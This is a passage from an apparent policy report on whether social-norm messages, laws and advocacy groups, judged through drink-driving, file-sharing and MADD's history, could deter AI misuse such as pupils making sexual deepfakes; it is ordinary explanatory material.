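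Randomised trials have not settled whether norm campaigns reduce student drinking. In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges to run a campaign or not. A second trial at 14 sites, subtitled "A Replication Failure" (DeJong and colleagues, 2009), did not reproduce the first trial's result. By 2015, a Cochrane review included three trials of such campaigns, only one of which had reduced problem drinking. According to *College environment* (2015), a summary by promoters of norm campaigns, the reviewers were more positive about face-to-face conversations comparing a student's drinking with other people's.

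One reason for the failures may be that posters often don't change what people believe about others. *An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence based social norms marketing campaign* reports that students in halls with and without a campaign had similar beliefs about how much others drank. The material also spread beyond the campaign halls. Of the students who answered, 393 remembered seeing it, but only 261 lived in halls with the campaign, so at least 132 people in the comparison halls believed they had seen it. Posters about deepfakes would probably spread too, as photographs in group chats, which would make a trial within one school hard to interpret.

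### "More and more people"

Researchers have tested dynamic messages mainly as a way to get people to eat less meat, a behaviour that is still unusual. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, published in Regression to the Meat by a researcher who has pooled studies of meat reduction, reviews the trials and finds mostly null results. Sparkman and colleagues put such messages on menus in four field experiments. Vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in three of them, not always significantly, and fell by 3.7 points in the fourth.

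In another trial, workplace cafeterias displayed banners, posters and floor stickers for eight weeks, with no detectable effect on vegetarian sales. When the researchers then asked 155 customers about them, 88 did not remember seeing anything, and only three could recall the message correctly.

Customers also have to believe that the trend exists and care about it. In one set of online experiments, messages changed what people thought the trend was but not what they wanted to eat. *Unpacking dynamic norms*, which pools 79 studies of environmental behaviour, suggests that results may be inconsistent because researchers word these messages in very different ways. For now, saying that "more and more" people do something looks like a fallback for campaigns that can't truthfully say "most" people do.

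### Pooled results and publication bias

Papakonstantinou and colleagues pooled 89 randomised trials of norm messages about health, with 85,759 participants aged 16 or over in developed countries. To compare trials that measured different things, they converted each result to Cohen's d. This is the difference between the average results of people who did and didn't get the message, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from person to person. If d is 0.1, about 54% of those who got the message do better than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

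Effects in individual trials ranged from d = −0.43, a harmful effect, to d = 1.19, a very large benefit, and 18 of the 89 were below zero. The average was 0.14 (0.1 in the abstract). After the researchers corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09.

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Suppose a message has no effect, and many teams each test it on 50 people who see it and 50 who don't. Their results will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. By the usual 5% test, a result is statistically significant only if it is beyond about 0.39 in either direction, and about one team in 40 will get a positive result that large by luck. If journals publish only those results, readers will see a series of small trials that all show a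 benefit of 0.39 or more. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.02, so a lucky result needs to be only about 0.04 to be significant. Publication bias therefore makes small published trials show larger effects than large ones.

The correction, called robust Bayesian meta-analysis, uses that trace. It fits many statistical models to the same trials. Some assume that the messages work on average and some that they don't, and some assume publication bias while others do not. The models that include bias handle it in one of two ways:

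- Selection models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one, and allow for the results that seem to be missing.
- Regression models fit a line such as d = μ + β × SE, where SE is a trial's standard error. The value of μ is the effect expected from a trial so large that its standard error is zero.

The method then averages all the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found very strong evidence of publication bias. Their data were about 260 times as likely under models that included it as under models that did not.

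*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on 144 results from 91 studies of attempts to make households and individuals greener without paying them. Only 32 of the results came from telling people how they compared with others. The rest came from information, commitments, appeals and similar approaches. The average benefit was d = 0.093 before correction and zero after. For social comparisons alone, it fell from 0.077 to 0.008. The average benefit was 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.137 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.028 in those with more than 500.

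Publication bias could cause this pattern, but so could real differences between small and large trials. Researchers running a small trial may take more trouble over each person, or choose people who are more open to change, and so have a larger effect. A regression model can't separate these differences from bias. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the evidence no longer favoured either zero or a real effect. The corrected figure for health messages may also depend on the choice of model, since it comes from the same family of models.

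Another result complicates the null finding. When Papakonstantinou and colleagues kept only the trials at low risk of bias in their design and reporting, the uncorrected average effect rose to 0.19. If poor methods had produced the whole effect, the average should have fallen.

### Why other reviews find an effect

Several reviews are more favourable. Lemmel and Morina (2024), in *Efficacy of social norm interventions on addictive behaviours*, pooled 37 trials and found a reduction of g = 0.12 (g is almost the same as d, with an adjustment for small samples). Tang and colleagues found an improvement of 0.08 in how health workers followed recommended practice. Papakonstantinou and colleagues got 0.14 without their correction, so the three reviews largely agree on the average effect in published trials but differ over how far to trust those trials. Tang and colleagues included only trials from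 peer-reviewed journals, where publication bias should be strongest.

The reviews also cover different people. Nearly all the trials in Lemmel and Morina's review concerned alcohol, whereas Papakonstantinou and colleagues left out trials on drinking and cannabis among students because there were enough of them to dominate the results. Messages about drinking might work better than messages about eating vegetables, especially for heavy drinkers who think their habits are normal. The exclusion of children under 16 matters more for AI misuse, since many of the boys who make deepfakes of classmates are 14 or 15.

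The most encouraging result for schools comes from research on tobacco. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Change in Social Norms around Tobacco Use* (Lahiri, Bingenheimer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 86 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.233 on tobacco use. Most of the programmes involved much more than messages. Teachers and trained pupils ran several classroom sessions, often with later refreshers, in which children practised refusing cigarettes. Programmes that used role models had the largest effects. Tang and colleagues found something similar among health workers. Messages from a credible source had an effect of 0.30, though that figure rests on just seven comparisons, while comparing workers with their colleagues had an effect of only 0.05 on its own.

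A 15-month statewide media campaign on alcohol was the longest in Papakonstantinou and colleagues' collection and had one of the largest effects. Most of the others sent a single message or letter. Repetition may be what matters, but one campaign is not enough evidence to tell.

The pooled trials also can't show which kind of message is best. Of the 89 trials, 79 used descriptive messages, four used injunctive ones and six combined them, and after correction no type stood out. Only 10 trials had asked people beforehand what they thought the norm was, so the others may have tried to correct misperceptions that people didn't have. Sarah Flecke, one of the researchers, said in the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* that the result "does not mean that social norms don't work as a communication strategy". A campaign that first checks for a misperception might do better than the average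 trial, but this has not yet been established.

### What an effect of 0.1 would mean

Suppose the uncorrected figure is right and a message has an effect of d = 0.1. To turn this into percentages, statisticians use the odds, meaning the proportion who do something divided by the proportion who don't. An effect of size d multiplies the odds of the unwanted behaviour by about

exp(−d × π/√3),

which for d = 0.1 is 0.834. If 20% of people do something, the odds are 0.25. The message brings them down to 0.209, which is about 17% of people. If 2% do it, the message brings the figure down to about 1.7%.

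Among 100,000 pupils of whom 2% would otherwise make a sexual deepfake, that means about 330 fewer would make one, which would be a good result for a message that costs little. With the corrected estimate of 0.01, the reduction is about 35. If the message backfired with an effect of 0.1, nearly 400 more pupils would make one.

It is difficult for a trial to tell these cases apart. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a result measured on a scale, such as a score for how acceptable pupils find deepfakes, the number needed in each group is

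n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = 0.1 this is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 altogether. For a yes-or-no result that falls from a proportion p₁ to p₂, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 20% to 17% takes about 2,600 people per group, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.7% takes about 32,000. Similarly, for household climate action, Hardaker and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of 0.028 takes at least 40,100 people in total.

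A school trial would need more participants, because researchers would have to assign whole schools to get the message or not, and pupils in the same school resemble each other. If 100 pupils took part in each school and 2% of the variation in behaviour lay between schools, the sample would have to be 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three, times as large. That is about 95,000 pupils from 950 schools in each group.

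Hardly any school system could do this for a poster. It makes more sense to measure something more common than making a deepfake, such as whether pupils would tell an adult about one or what they think their friends would say. But these are easier to change, and the meat experiments show that people can change their beliefs about a norm without changing what they do.

### Rules for a message about AI misuse

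The evidence supports a few rules, though more for avoiding harm than for achieving success.

- Don't advertise how common the misuse is. Legislators and head teachers need figures on the number of pupils who have made deepfakes, but an assembly doesn't. Even a reassuring figure can backfire. In a year group of 150, "98% of you have never made one" tells boys who thought that nobody had that about three of their classmates have.
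- Use a majority message only where an anonymous survey has shown that people misjudge their friends. "Most boys in this year think sharing these pictures is pathetic" might work if boys had assumed the opposite.
- Say plainly what not to do. "Don't share it, and don't ask to see it" is closer to the most successful sign in the Petrified Forest than a paragraph about the growing threat of AI. There is no need to name the apps.
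- Give credit to people who already behave well. Pupils who report a picture, or builders who turn down a request for a model of a real person, may need to hear that others respect them for it.
- Use "more and more people refuse" only where there is a visible trend, for example when several well-known builders have recently removed their models of real people.
- Choose the messenger carefully and go back more than once. The tobacco programmes suggest that a respected older pupil over several sessions is a better investment than a poster.
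- Test the message on a small group before using it widely. *Avoiding the Boomerang* describes how researchers showed 30 anti-drug advertisements to some of 3,608 pupils in 10 schools and asked them to rate each one. Ratings alone aren't enough, because young people liked the national anti-drug advertisements too. The test should also ask pupils how many others they think make deepfakes, and compare their answers with those of pupils who didn't see the message. If the number goes up, the message needs rewriting.

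## Backing a norm with law: drink-driving and file-sharing

Breath tests, licence suspensions and courts backed up campaigns against drink-driving, and drink-driving deaths have fallen substantially since 1980. Campaigns by record and film companies against online copying also had legal backing, but never came close to stopping it. Comparing the two helps show when a law against an AI misuse would strengthen a norm and when people would ignore the law.

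### Deterrence and the expressive effect of law

Since Gary Becker's work in 1968, economists have usually explained deterrence by assuming that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the penalty they expect:

expected penalty = p × F,

where p is the probability of punishment and F is what the punishment costs the offender. A 1% chance of a $10,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100. For drink-driving, p is small. Sloan (2020), in *Drinking and Driving*, puts the chance that police will stop or arrest a drunk driver at 0.02 at the very most, and courts don't convict everyone the police arrest. The risk mounts up with repetition, however. Someone who drives drunk 50 times a year, with a 1% chance of arrest each time, has about a 40% chance of at least one arrest. A boy who makes a single deepfake runs the risk once.

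The expressive effect doesn't depend on fear. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) distinguishes using law for "making statements" from using it to control behaviour directly. Sunstein thinks lawmakers may legitimately use such statements to change norms, but should not pass a law with bad consequences, however noble its statement seems. The legal scholar Richard McAdams stresses that a new law can show people that their neighbours disapprove of something more than they had thought. Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, argues that a law can tip a group from one norm to another without changing anyone's values. This would work for Bicchieri's conditional followers, who only need to believe that others will comply.

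Feldman and Nadler (2005) explain in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms* that, on this view, the law changes the norm, and the norm then changes behaviour.

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, concluded from experiments that laws shift norms. They gave 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China short descriptions of actions that become illegal past some threshold, and measured how socially acceptable people thought them. An action just over the threshold does hardly more harm than one just under it, so a sharp difference in disapproval probably comes from the law. The results fit a model in which people care what others will infer about their character. But the effect may not reach every group, as Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law depends partly on their commitments to groups they belong to. A model builder whose online friends regard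 all restrictions as censorship might take a new law as a reason to defy it.

It is less certain that a changed norm then changes behaviour. In December 2014 Scotland lowered its drink-drive limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England and Wales kept theirs. The punishment for exceeding the limit stayed the same. Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, used three methods to compare Scotland's 31 local authorities with 347 in England and Wales. Public feeling against drink-driving grew, but people did not drink less or use their cars less, and there was no effect on any type of collision, from fatal crashes to those causing slight injuries. Francesconi and James attribute this mainly to weak police enforcement and the lack of a cheaper way to get home. They also found that extra alcohol between the new limit and the old one raised the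 number of collisions only a little, so the change had little scope to save lives.

*The behavioral impact of drinking and driving laws* (2008) is more encouraging about attitudes. It reports that people who agreed with the goals of the laws were less likely to drink and drive, while actual enforcement rates made no difference. Drivers don't know the arrest rate in their state, so their own estimate of the risk may matter more. But behaviour could also shape agreement, since someone who regularly drives home drunk has a reason to think the laws excessive. Durna (2009), in *MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), drunk driving Laws, and deterrence*, also reports strong evidence that deterrent laws changed people's attitudes as well as their behaviour.

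### The day-care fine

A badly chosen penalty can weaken a norm. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly arrived after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. After a four-week count of late arrivals, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were 10 minutes late or more. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation.

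| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had previously held back because they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often; the owner might have refused to keep the child. Once there was a fine, parents could assume that nothing worse would follow, and they still assumed this after it was removed. Another explanation is that parents began to see the teacher's extra time as a service with a price instead of a favour. The price was also reasonable, since 10 shekels would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting.

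Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), they repeated the experiment at ten centres, with records for each family. Lateness went up again, and rose further after the fine ended. The families that were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most.

A survey version, *Is a Fine Still a Price?* by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, gave the opposite result. It described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how late they expected to be. Participants expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift. The field studies deserve more weight on this point because they recorded what real parents did, but together they cover only 20 centres in one country and come from the same two researchers.

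A small, fixed penalty for AI misuse carries the same risk. If a school gives one detention for each fake nude, a boy may decide the picture is worth a detention. Similarly, the $100,000 that Briver agreed to pay in San Francisco could have looked like a business expense if the settlement had not included a permanent injunction.

### Why drink-driving fell

Cowen, in *How the war on drunk driving was won*, describes a grandfather, a conscientious Essex doctor, who sometimes drove home drunk from the opera or the golf club. He cut back after a police officer stopped him for driving too slowly. Cowen argues that deterrence and norms reinforce each other, because enforcement makes an offence rarer, people then see it as less normal, and their disapproval makes it rarer still.

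The death figures fit this account but exaggerate the effect. UK deaths from drink-driving accidents fell by 85% between 1980 and 2020, from 1,450 to 220. Cowen notes that total road deaths fell much more slowly, from around 6,000 to 1,500. But subtracting drink-driving deaths from both totals shows that other road deaths still fell by about 72%, so safer cars and better hospitals would probably have prevented most of the drink-driving deaths anyway. Researchers therefore usually look at the proportion of drivers in fatal crashes who had been drinking.

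In the United States, press coverage, activism, law and attitudes to drink-driving all changed within a few years. During the 1970s, 29 states had lowered their drinking ages. *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age* (Grant, 2011) describes how the mood then turned. Newspapers, which had almost ignored drink-driving, ran hundreds of stories about it after 1981. Activists founded hundreds of organisations, the best known of which is Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and states passed hundreds of laws between 1984 and 1986. In 1988 a safety campaigner told Congress that it was "no longer funny for Johnny Carson to joke about the issue."

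Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, tried to separate the causes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency. Her model estimates the probability p that a driver in a fatal crash had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more, roughly in the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (age, sex and circumstances of the crash) + c × (alcohol drunk per person) + d × (state laws in force).

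She ran it with none of the changing factors, then with some of them, then with all of them, and compared the results for 1998.

| Changes since 1981 in the model | Predicted share of drivers at 0.08 or more | Additional fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.349 | |
| Population | 0.274 | 0.075 |
| Population and alcohol consumption | 0.269 | 0.005 |
| Population, alcohol consumption and state laws | 0.214 | 0.055 |

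Over half of the total fall of 0.135 comes from changes in the population, with fewer young drivers and more women, who are much less likely to drink and drive. About 40% comes from five kinds of law. Two set limits on blood alcohol, one raised the drinking age to 21, one set a near-zero limit for drivers under 21, and one let officials take away a driver's licence quickly after a failed test.

Dang's model includes no measure of activism or police effort, because she had no yearly count of activist groups' chapters in each state and because neither arrest numbers nor the mere existence of checkpoints correlated significantly with the trend. She accepts that part of the reduction credited to laws comes from the enforcement and publicity that made them work.

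This is a case of omitted-variable bias. In a simple linear model, if β is the true effect of the laws, γ is the effect of activism, and δ is how much more activism there is where the laws are in force, then a model that leaves out activism will estimate the effect of the laws as

β + γδ.

If the laws alone cut the share by 0.020 and the activism that came with them cut it by another 0.035, the estimated effect of the laws would be the full 0.055. Dang's model isn't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to it, but the bias works in the same way. Some of the effect of changing attitudes could also be included in the part of the decline attributed to population changes, since disapproval grew over the same years as drivers aged.

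In *The Dynamics of Drinking and Driving in the U.S.* (2010), Darren Grant attributes far less of the decline to legislation. He uses the share of drivers in fatal accidents who had drunk any alcohol, and finds that seven important laws explain only one-sixth of the fall in that share between 1975 and 2004, while social forces had more than twice the effect of those laws. The journalist Kevin Drum, who published one of Grant's charts, interprets social forces as stigma and calculates that stigma accounts for about half of the decline once population change is set aside. Together, these figures imply that population change caused at most about a third of the fall, compared with more than half in Dang's model.

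The two studies cover different years and count different drivers, so they need not match. "Social forces" is also a broad term that could include publicity and activism as well as stigma. Neither side is entirely neutral. Grant argues that NHTSA, which promoted the drinking age of 21, lacked the neutrality and expertise to judge the evidence for it. Early studies comparing many states over time estimated that raising the drinking age cut deaths among the affected drivers by about 13%, while later ones estimated 6 or 7% on average. But Choose Responsibility, a group critical of the drinking age of 21, paid for Grant's paper on the subject.

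Laws probably caused between a sixth and two-fifths of the fall, and the higher figure includes the effects of policing and activism. Stigma may have contributed as much or more, although nobody has measured its effect directly. According to Drum, the level of drink-driving has been flat since the mid-1990s, which suggests that the effect of stigma has also reached a limit.

### Swift penalties and visible policing

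*Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman, 1991) compared many kinds of American drink-driving law. The most effective was an automatic one-year loss of licence imposed by officials without a court hearing, which the paper estimated would have cut deaths by 9%. Relatively large mandatory fines cut deaths by 5 or 6%, but mandatory jail sentences had no detectable deterrent effect. According to Sam Houston State University, Don Freeman's study of the 50 states from 1982 to 2004 similarly found that laws suspending licences immediately reduced deaths consistently, while lowering the legal blood-alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 had little or no effect. These results agree with an old finding in psychology, which Gneezy and Rustichini mention, that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate.

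(Dang did find a benefit from the 0.08 limit, but she warns that her method is not ideal for judging individual laws.)

At a checkpoint, police stop passing drivers and test some or all of them. *The effects of drink-driving checkpoints on crashes* (2009), which pools earlier studies, estimates that checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by at least 17%. The effect was greatest in the first six months. Perhaps drivers overestimate their chance of being tested when checkpoints are new, then learn how low it is. Studies with a control group found smaller reductions than those without, so some of the apparent benefit probably comes from other changes at the time.

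Police and schools could copy some of this for AI misuse. A school that acted within days on every deepfake report would probably deter more pupils than a severe sentence imposed a year later in one case out of a hundred. There is no obvious equivalent of a checkpoint, though, because random police searches of people's phones would seriously invade their privacy.

### Advertising alongside enforcement

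In *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an American panel of public-health experts, recommends advertising campaigns against drink-driving. It bases this advice on Elder and colleagues' 2004 review of eight studies. In the seven studies that measured alcohol-related crashes, the median fall was 13%, and the middle half of results ranged from 6% to 14%. Advertisements about arrest did no better or worse than those about injury and other social consequences. In the Australian state of Victoria, a campaign that cost about $400,000 a month saved an estimated $8.3 million a month.

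The recommendation has conditions. Planners tested these messages in advance and mostly paid for advertising slots, so that the audience saw the advertisements often. The campaigns also ran alongside other measures against drink-driving, such as highly visible policing, and the Task Force says it is unclear whether the campaigns would work without those measures.

Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), in *Effectiveness of mass media campaigns for reducing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes*, reviewed 19 studies and were not convinced that the campaigns worked. Across the seven studies that could be pooled, the relative risk was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06), or no change. The College of Policing's *Drink-driving media campaigns*, written for police forces in England and Wales, also finds no overall effect and rates the quality of the evidence as low.

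Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers summarised the results. The College of Policing apparently relied on the same eight studies as the Task Force. The Task Force reported the median result and noted that crashes usually fell, while the College concluded that the overall effect was not statistically significant. Both can be right, since several small studies may all find a reduction without any of them being precise.

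Yadav and Kobayashi also used a slightly different measure. To allow for general trends in road safety, their pooled figure is mostly based on the change in alcohol-related crashes as a share of all crashes. If 300 of 1,000 crashes are alcohol-related and a campaign prevents 13% of those 300, then 261 of the remaining 961 are alcohol-related. The share falls from 30% to about 27.2%, a relative drop of only 9.5%.

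The campaigns they pooled also differed. One ran for three years in Victoria. Another ran in the United States over three weekends around Labor Day in 2006, and its study only compared that year's alcohol-related deaths, 17,602, with the previous year's 17,590. Averaging the two cannot show whether a long, well-funded campaign works. The eight earlier studies have the opposite weakness. Their reviewers admitted that these covered a highly select group of intensive, high-quality campaigns.

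In Yadav and Kobayashi's review, studies that isolated the effect of advertising found a median fall of 15.1%, while studies that combined advertising with extra enforcement found 8.6%. This difference doesn't show that policing gets in the way, because "isolated" often means only that researchers separated the two effects statistically. Victoria had introduced random breath tests and speed cameras, and New Zealand had compulsory breath tests, so neither place tested advertising without police. Nor do these studies prove that advertising adds much to policing, because the pooled study of checkpoints found no sign that paid publicity made them more effective.

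One New Zealand study in the review found that advertising aimed at young adults had no detectable effect on fatal crashes among men aged 15 to 34, though it estimated large falls among older men and young women. People who were already fairly cautious may have been the easiest to persuade, a possibility relevant to campaigns against deepfakes.

### File-sharing

Copying music and films online is the closest digital precedent for many AI misuses. People do it at home with free software, and a copy is as good as the original. When a court ruling forced the music-sharing service Napster to close in 2001, its users moved to other networks, much as the banned Civitai models later turned up on Hugging Face. The American record industry began suing individual file-sharers in 2003 and sued thousands of them, but it gave up these mass lawsuits in 2008 without having ended file-sharing.

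Being sued was frightening, but the risk to any one file-sharer was tiny. Suppose that 10 million people share files, record companies sue 10,000 of them each year, and each pays $4,000 to settle. The expected penalty is then 0.001 × $4,000, or $4 a year, less than the price of an album. Companies could try to compensate by seeking enormous damages, but many people would think it unfair to ruin a student over a few songs, and might become more sympathetic to file-sharers.

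The film industry's best-known anti-piracy advertisement began with the words "You wouldn't steal a car" and compared downloading a film with theft. Viewers could reject the comparison, because the owner of a stolen car no longer has it, whereas a musician whose song is copied still has the song and loses only a sale that might never have happened. The advertisement also ran in cinemas and on DVDs, so much of its audience had already paid. It could not correct a misperception about the norm among young people who copied music, because they were probably right that their friends did it too and saw nothing wrong with it.

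This made file-sharing a hard test for expressive law, and Feldman and Nadler chose it for an experiment on which features of copyright law affect people's opinions of an act. A drink-driving law reinforced a disapproval that much of the public had begun to feel, but to accept copyright law, file-sharers had to disapprove of something that they and their friends did every week.

Cheap legal services then gave people an alternative to copying. By the early 2010s listeners could stream almost any song on Spotify and similar services, free with advertisements or for a modest monthly fee, and streaming was usually easier than searching for a file that might be mislabelled or carry a virus. Listeners could stop copying without changing their minds about it. It is hard to say how much streaming contributed to the decline in music copying, because smartphones and fast mobile connections spread at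 the same time. Film copying has been more persistent, probably in part because viewers need several subscriptions to see everything they want.

### What makes a law likely to help

Four conditions seem to separate drink-driving from file-sharing. No trial has tested them together, so they are a rough guide.

- **Other people can see the offence.** Friends who watch someone drink four pints and pick up the car keys can object, offer a lift or take the keys. Nobody sees a teenager download an album in a bedroom.
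- **Offenders run a real risk of a prompt penalty.** The risk on one journey may be small, but drivers meet police cars and checkpoints, and a licence can go within days.
- **There is an acceptable alternative.** People can take a taxi, drink less or agree on a sober driver. Scotland's stricter limit did little where getting home by other means had become no cheaper, and music copying lost much of its appeal once streaming arrived.
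- **Many people already disapprove.** In a 1983 Gallup poll, over three-quarters of Americans supported a national drinking age of 21, a year before Congress acted. The law did not have to create a norm from nothing.

The main AI misuses meet these conditions unevenly.

| Misuse | Visible to others? | Real chance of detection? | Acceptable alternative? | Prior disapproval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
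| Sexual deepfakes made by pupils | Often, if the maker shows friends | Fair once a picture spreads, poor if it stays private | Doubtful | Strong among adults, unclear among boys |
| Sexual deepfakes made by adults in private | Rarely | Low | Lawful pornography, for some users | Strong, but few users meet it |
| Deceptive election videos | Yes, though the maker may be hidden | Fair for known firms, low for anonymous groups | Openly labelled AI videos | Strong, but voters forgive their own party |
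| Voice-clone fraud | Only to the victim, often too late | Low | None that pays as well | Almost universal |
| Releasing a dangerous open-weight model | Yes | High for a known company, low for an anonymous builder | Staged release or access through a company's servers | Divided among developers |

A new law against voice-clone fraud could add little to people's existing disapproval of it, so its value would depend on whether it helped investigators trace the criminals.

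The main obstacle to deterring pupils from making sexual deepfakes is the lack of a lawful alternative. A drinker who wants to get home can take a taxi, but a boy who wants a fake nude of a particular girl has no lawful substitute. If he wants to impress his friends, the only real substitute is another way of impressing them. Detection is more likely than it seems, because he can't impress his friends without showing them the picture, and any of them can report it. Legislators can therefore do more to deter boys who share pictures than boys who make them and tell nobody, although a law against making them might still have an expressive effect on both groups.

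Known developers come closest to meeting all four conditions. A company cannot publish a model secretly, it can use staged release instead, and regulators can locate it. But agreement is missing, because many open-source developers do not think publishing a model is wrong. A law that most of them oppose could repeat the experience of copyright law, with developers moving their work to anonymous accounts or to countries with looser rules.

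The drink-driving evidence also supports targeting suppliers. Chaloupka and colleagues found that "dram shop" laws, which make bars liable for harm done by drunk customers they served, cut road deaths by about 5 or 6%, roughly as much as large mandatory fines for drivers. There are fewer bars than drinkers, and bars stay in one place and have a licence to lose. A company that sells a face-swapping app through a major app store is in much the same position, unlike an anonymous website that can reopen under a new name within a week.

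## Building an advocacy organisation

Someone has to keep asking for laws like these after the newspapers lose interest. Among groups that do this, researchers have studied Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) most closely. Candy Lightner founded it in California in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Lerner's *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* describes how a journalist, Doris Aiken, had already started Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) in 1978, after a very drunk driver killed two teenagers in upstate New York. MADD became far better known, partly, it seems, because it chose to limit its demands.

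### How MADD worked

MADD's largest source of seed money was NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, according to the US National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018). Alcohol manufacturers gave a total of $50,000 but had stopped contributing by the mid-1980s. By 1985 MADD had a budget of nearly $10 million and 377 chapters, with at least one in every state except Montana. Between 1981 and 1986 the states passed 729 laws on drinking and driving, or more than two per state each year. MADD can't take credit for all of them, since other activists, federal officials and the press were also pushing for action.

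Its spokespeople were victims, mostly parents and other relatives of children killed as passengers or pedestrians, so nobody could blame the dead for their own deaths. Each president could tell a similar story of a happy family, an unjust death and a parent who decided to act. The national presidency rotates among victims, while a professional chief executive and permanent staff run the organisation.

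*Prevention of Drinking and Driving* (Hingson, 1996) describes how Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) followed the research on which laws worked, presented it to state legislators, and graded each state in a national report card. A report card costs little to produce, and it gives reporters in badly graded states an easy story. In 2000 MADD also brought 435 young people, from every congressional district, to a summit to ask Congress to make all states adopt a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%.

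Wolfson (1995), as summarised by the National Academies, examined why MADD did better in some states than in others at getting the drinking age raised to 21. Lobbying and what Wolfson calls legitimacy explained more of the difference than membership size, revenue or level of organisation. Legitimacy came from having many victims as members and a state president whom drink-driving had affected personally. Legislators find it harder to dismiss bereaved mothers than lobbyists.

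Wolfson's result is encouraging for small groups, but it comes from chapters of a single organisation that had victims at its centre, so it can't show what a group without victims could achieve. States with many drink-driving deaths may have had both more bereaved members and more willing legislators. And after 1984, any state that kept its drinking age below 21 stood to lose federal highway money, whatever its local chapter did.

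In a 2002 paper that the National Academies cite, Itzhak Yanovitzky found that news coverage of drink-driving influenced state and federal legislators, and that the laws they passed then changed how people behaved. MADD had done much to prompt that coverage. His earlier dissertation, *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change* (2000), analysed 15,914 news stories from 1978 to 1995. It found that activists helped to put drink-driving in the news, but had no more influence on the coverage than policymakers did. Policymakers followed the solutions that the press advocated, and coverage affected them mainly in periods when they were already passing many laws. Coverage made only a small separate contribution to public disapproval. Several of the dissertation's tests rest on only 17 or 18 yearly figures, so they are weak evidence of cause. If the findings are right, a campaign gains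 most from publicity when it has a bill ready for legislators to vote on.

Staff and money may matter more once a law exists. An American anti-smoking programme sent $114 million to 17 states over eight years. The National Academies report that results were better in states with experienced staff and agencies that worked well together.

### Why it lost force

The sociologist Craig Reinarman, quoted by the National Academies, argued in 1988 that MADD succeeded largely because it fit the Reagan administration's morality and policies. MADD blamed individual drivers and wanted them punished. It did not attack alcohol advertising, so the drinks companies, advertisers and broadcasters had little reason to fight it, and some reason to prefer it to critics who did. The news media treated RID, which called for advertising restrictions, differently. Avoiding the subject of advertising was key to MADD's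 success on television news in the 1980s.

In the late 1990s MADD added the prevention of underage drinking to its mission and joined coalitions that wanted higher alcohol taxes and voluntary limits on advertising. It never repeated its earlier success, though the wider mission may not be the cause. By then most people already condemned drink-driving, reporters had lost interest, and many of the laws MADD wanted were in force. Federal funding to help police enforce underage drinking laws also fell from $25 million in 2010 to nothing a few years later.

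Drunk drivers killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. That was slightly fewer than in 2023 but 17% more than in 2019, and deaths had risen in 37 states since 2019. Total traffic deaths also remained well above their pre-pandemic level, so drinking can't explain the whole rise. MADD now wants NHTSA to require every new car to have technology that detects an impaired driver. This would be the road-safety equivalent of a safeguard inside an AI model, because it would work even on drivers who don't care what others think of them.

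### Four choices for an organiser

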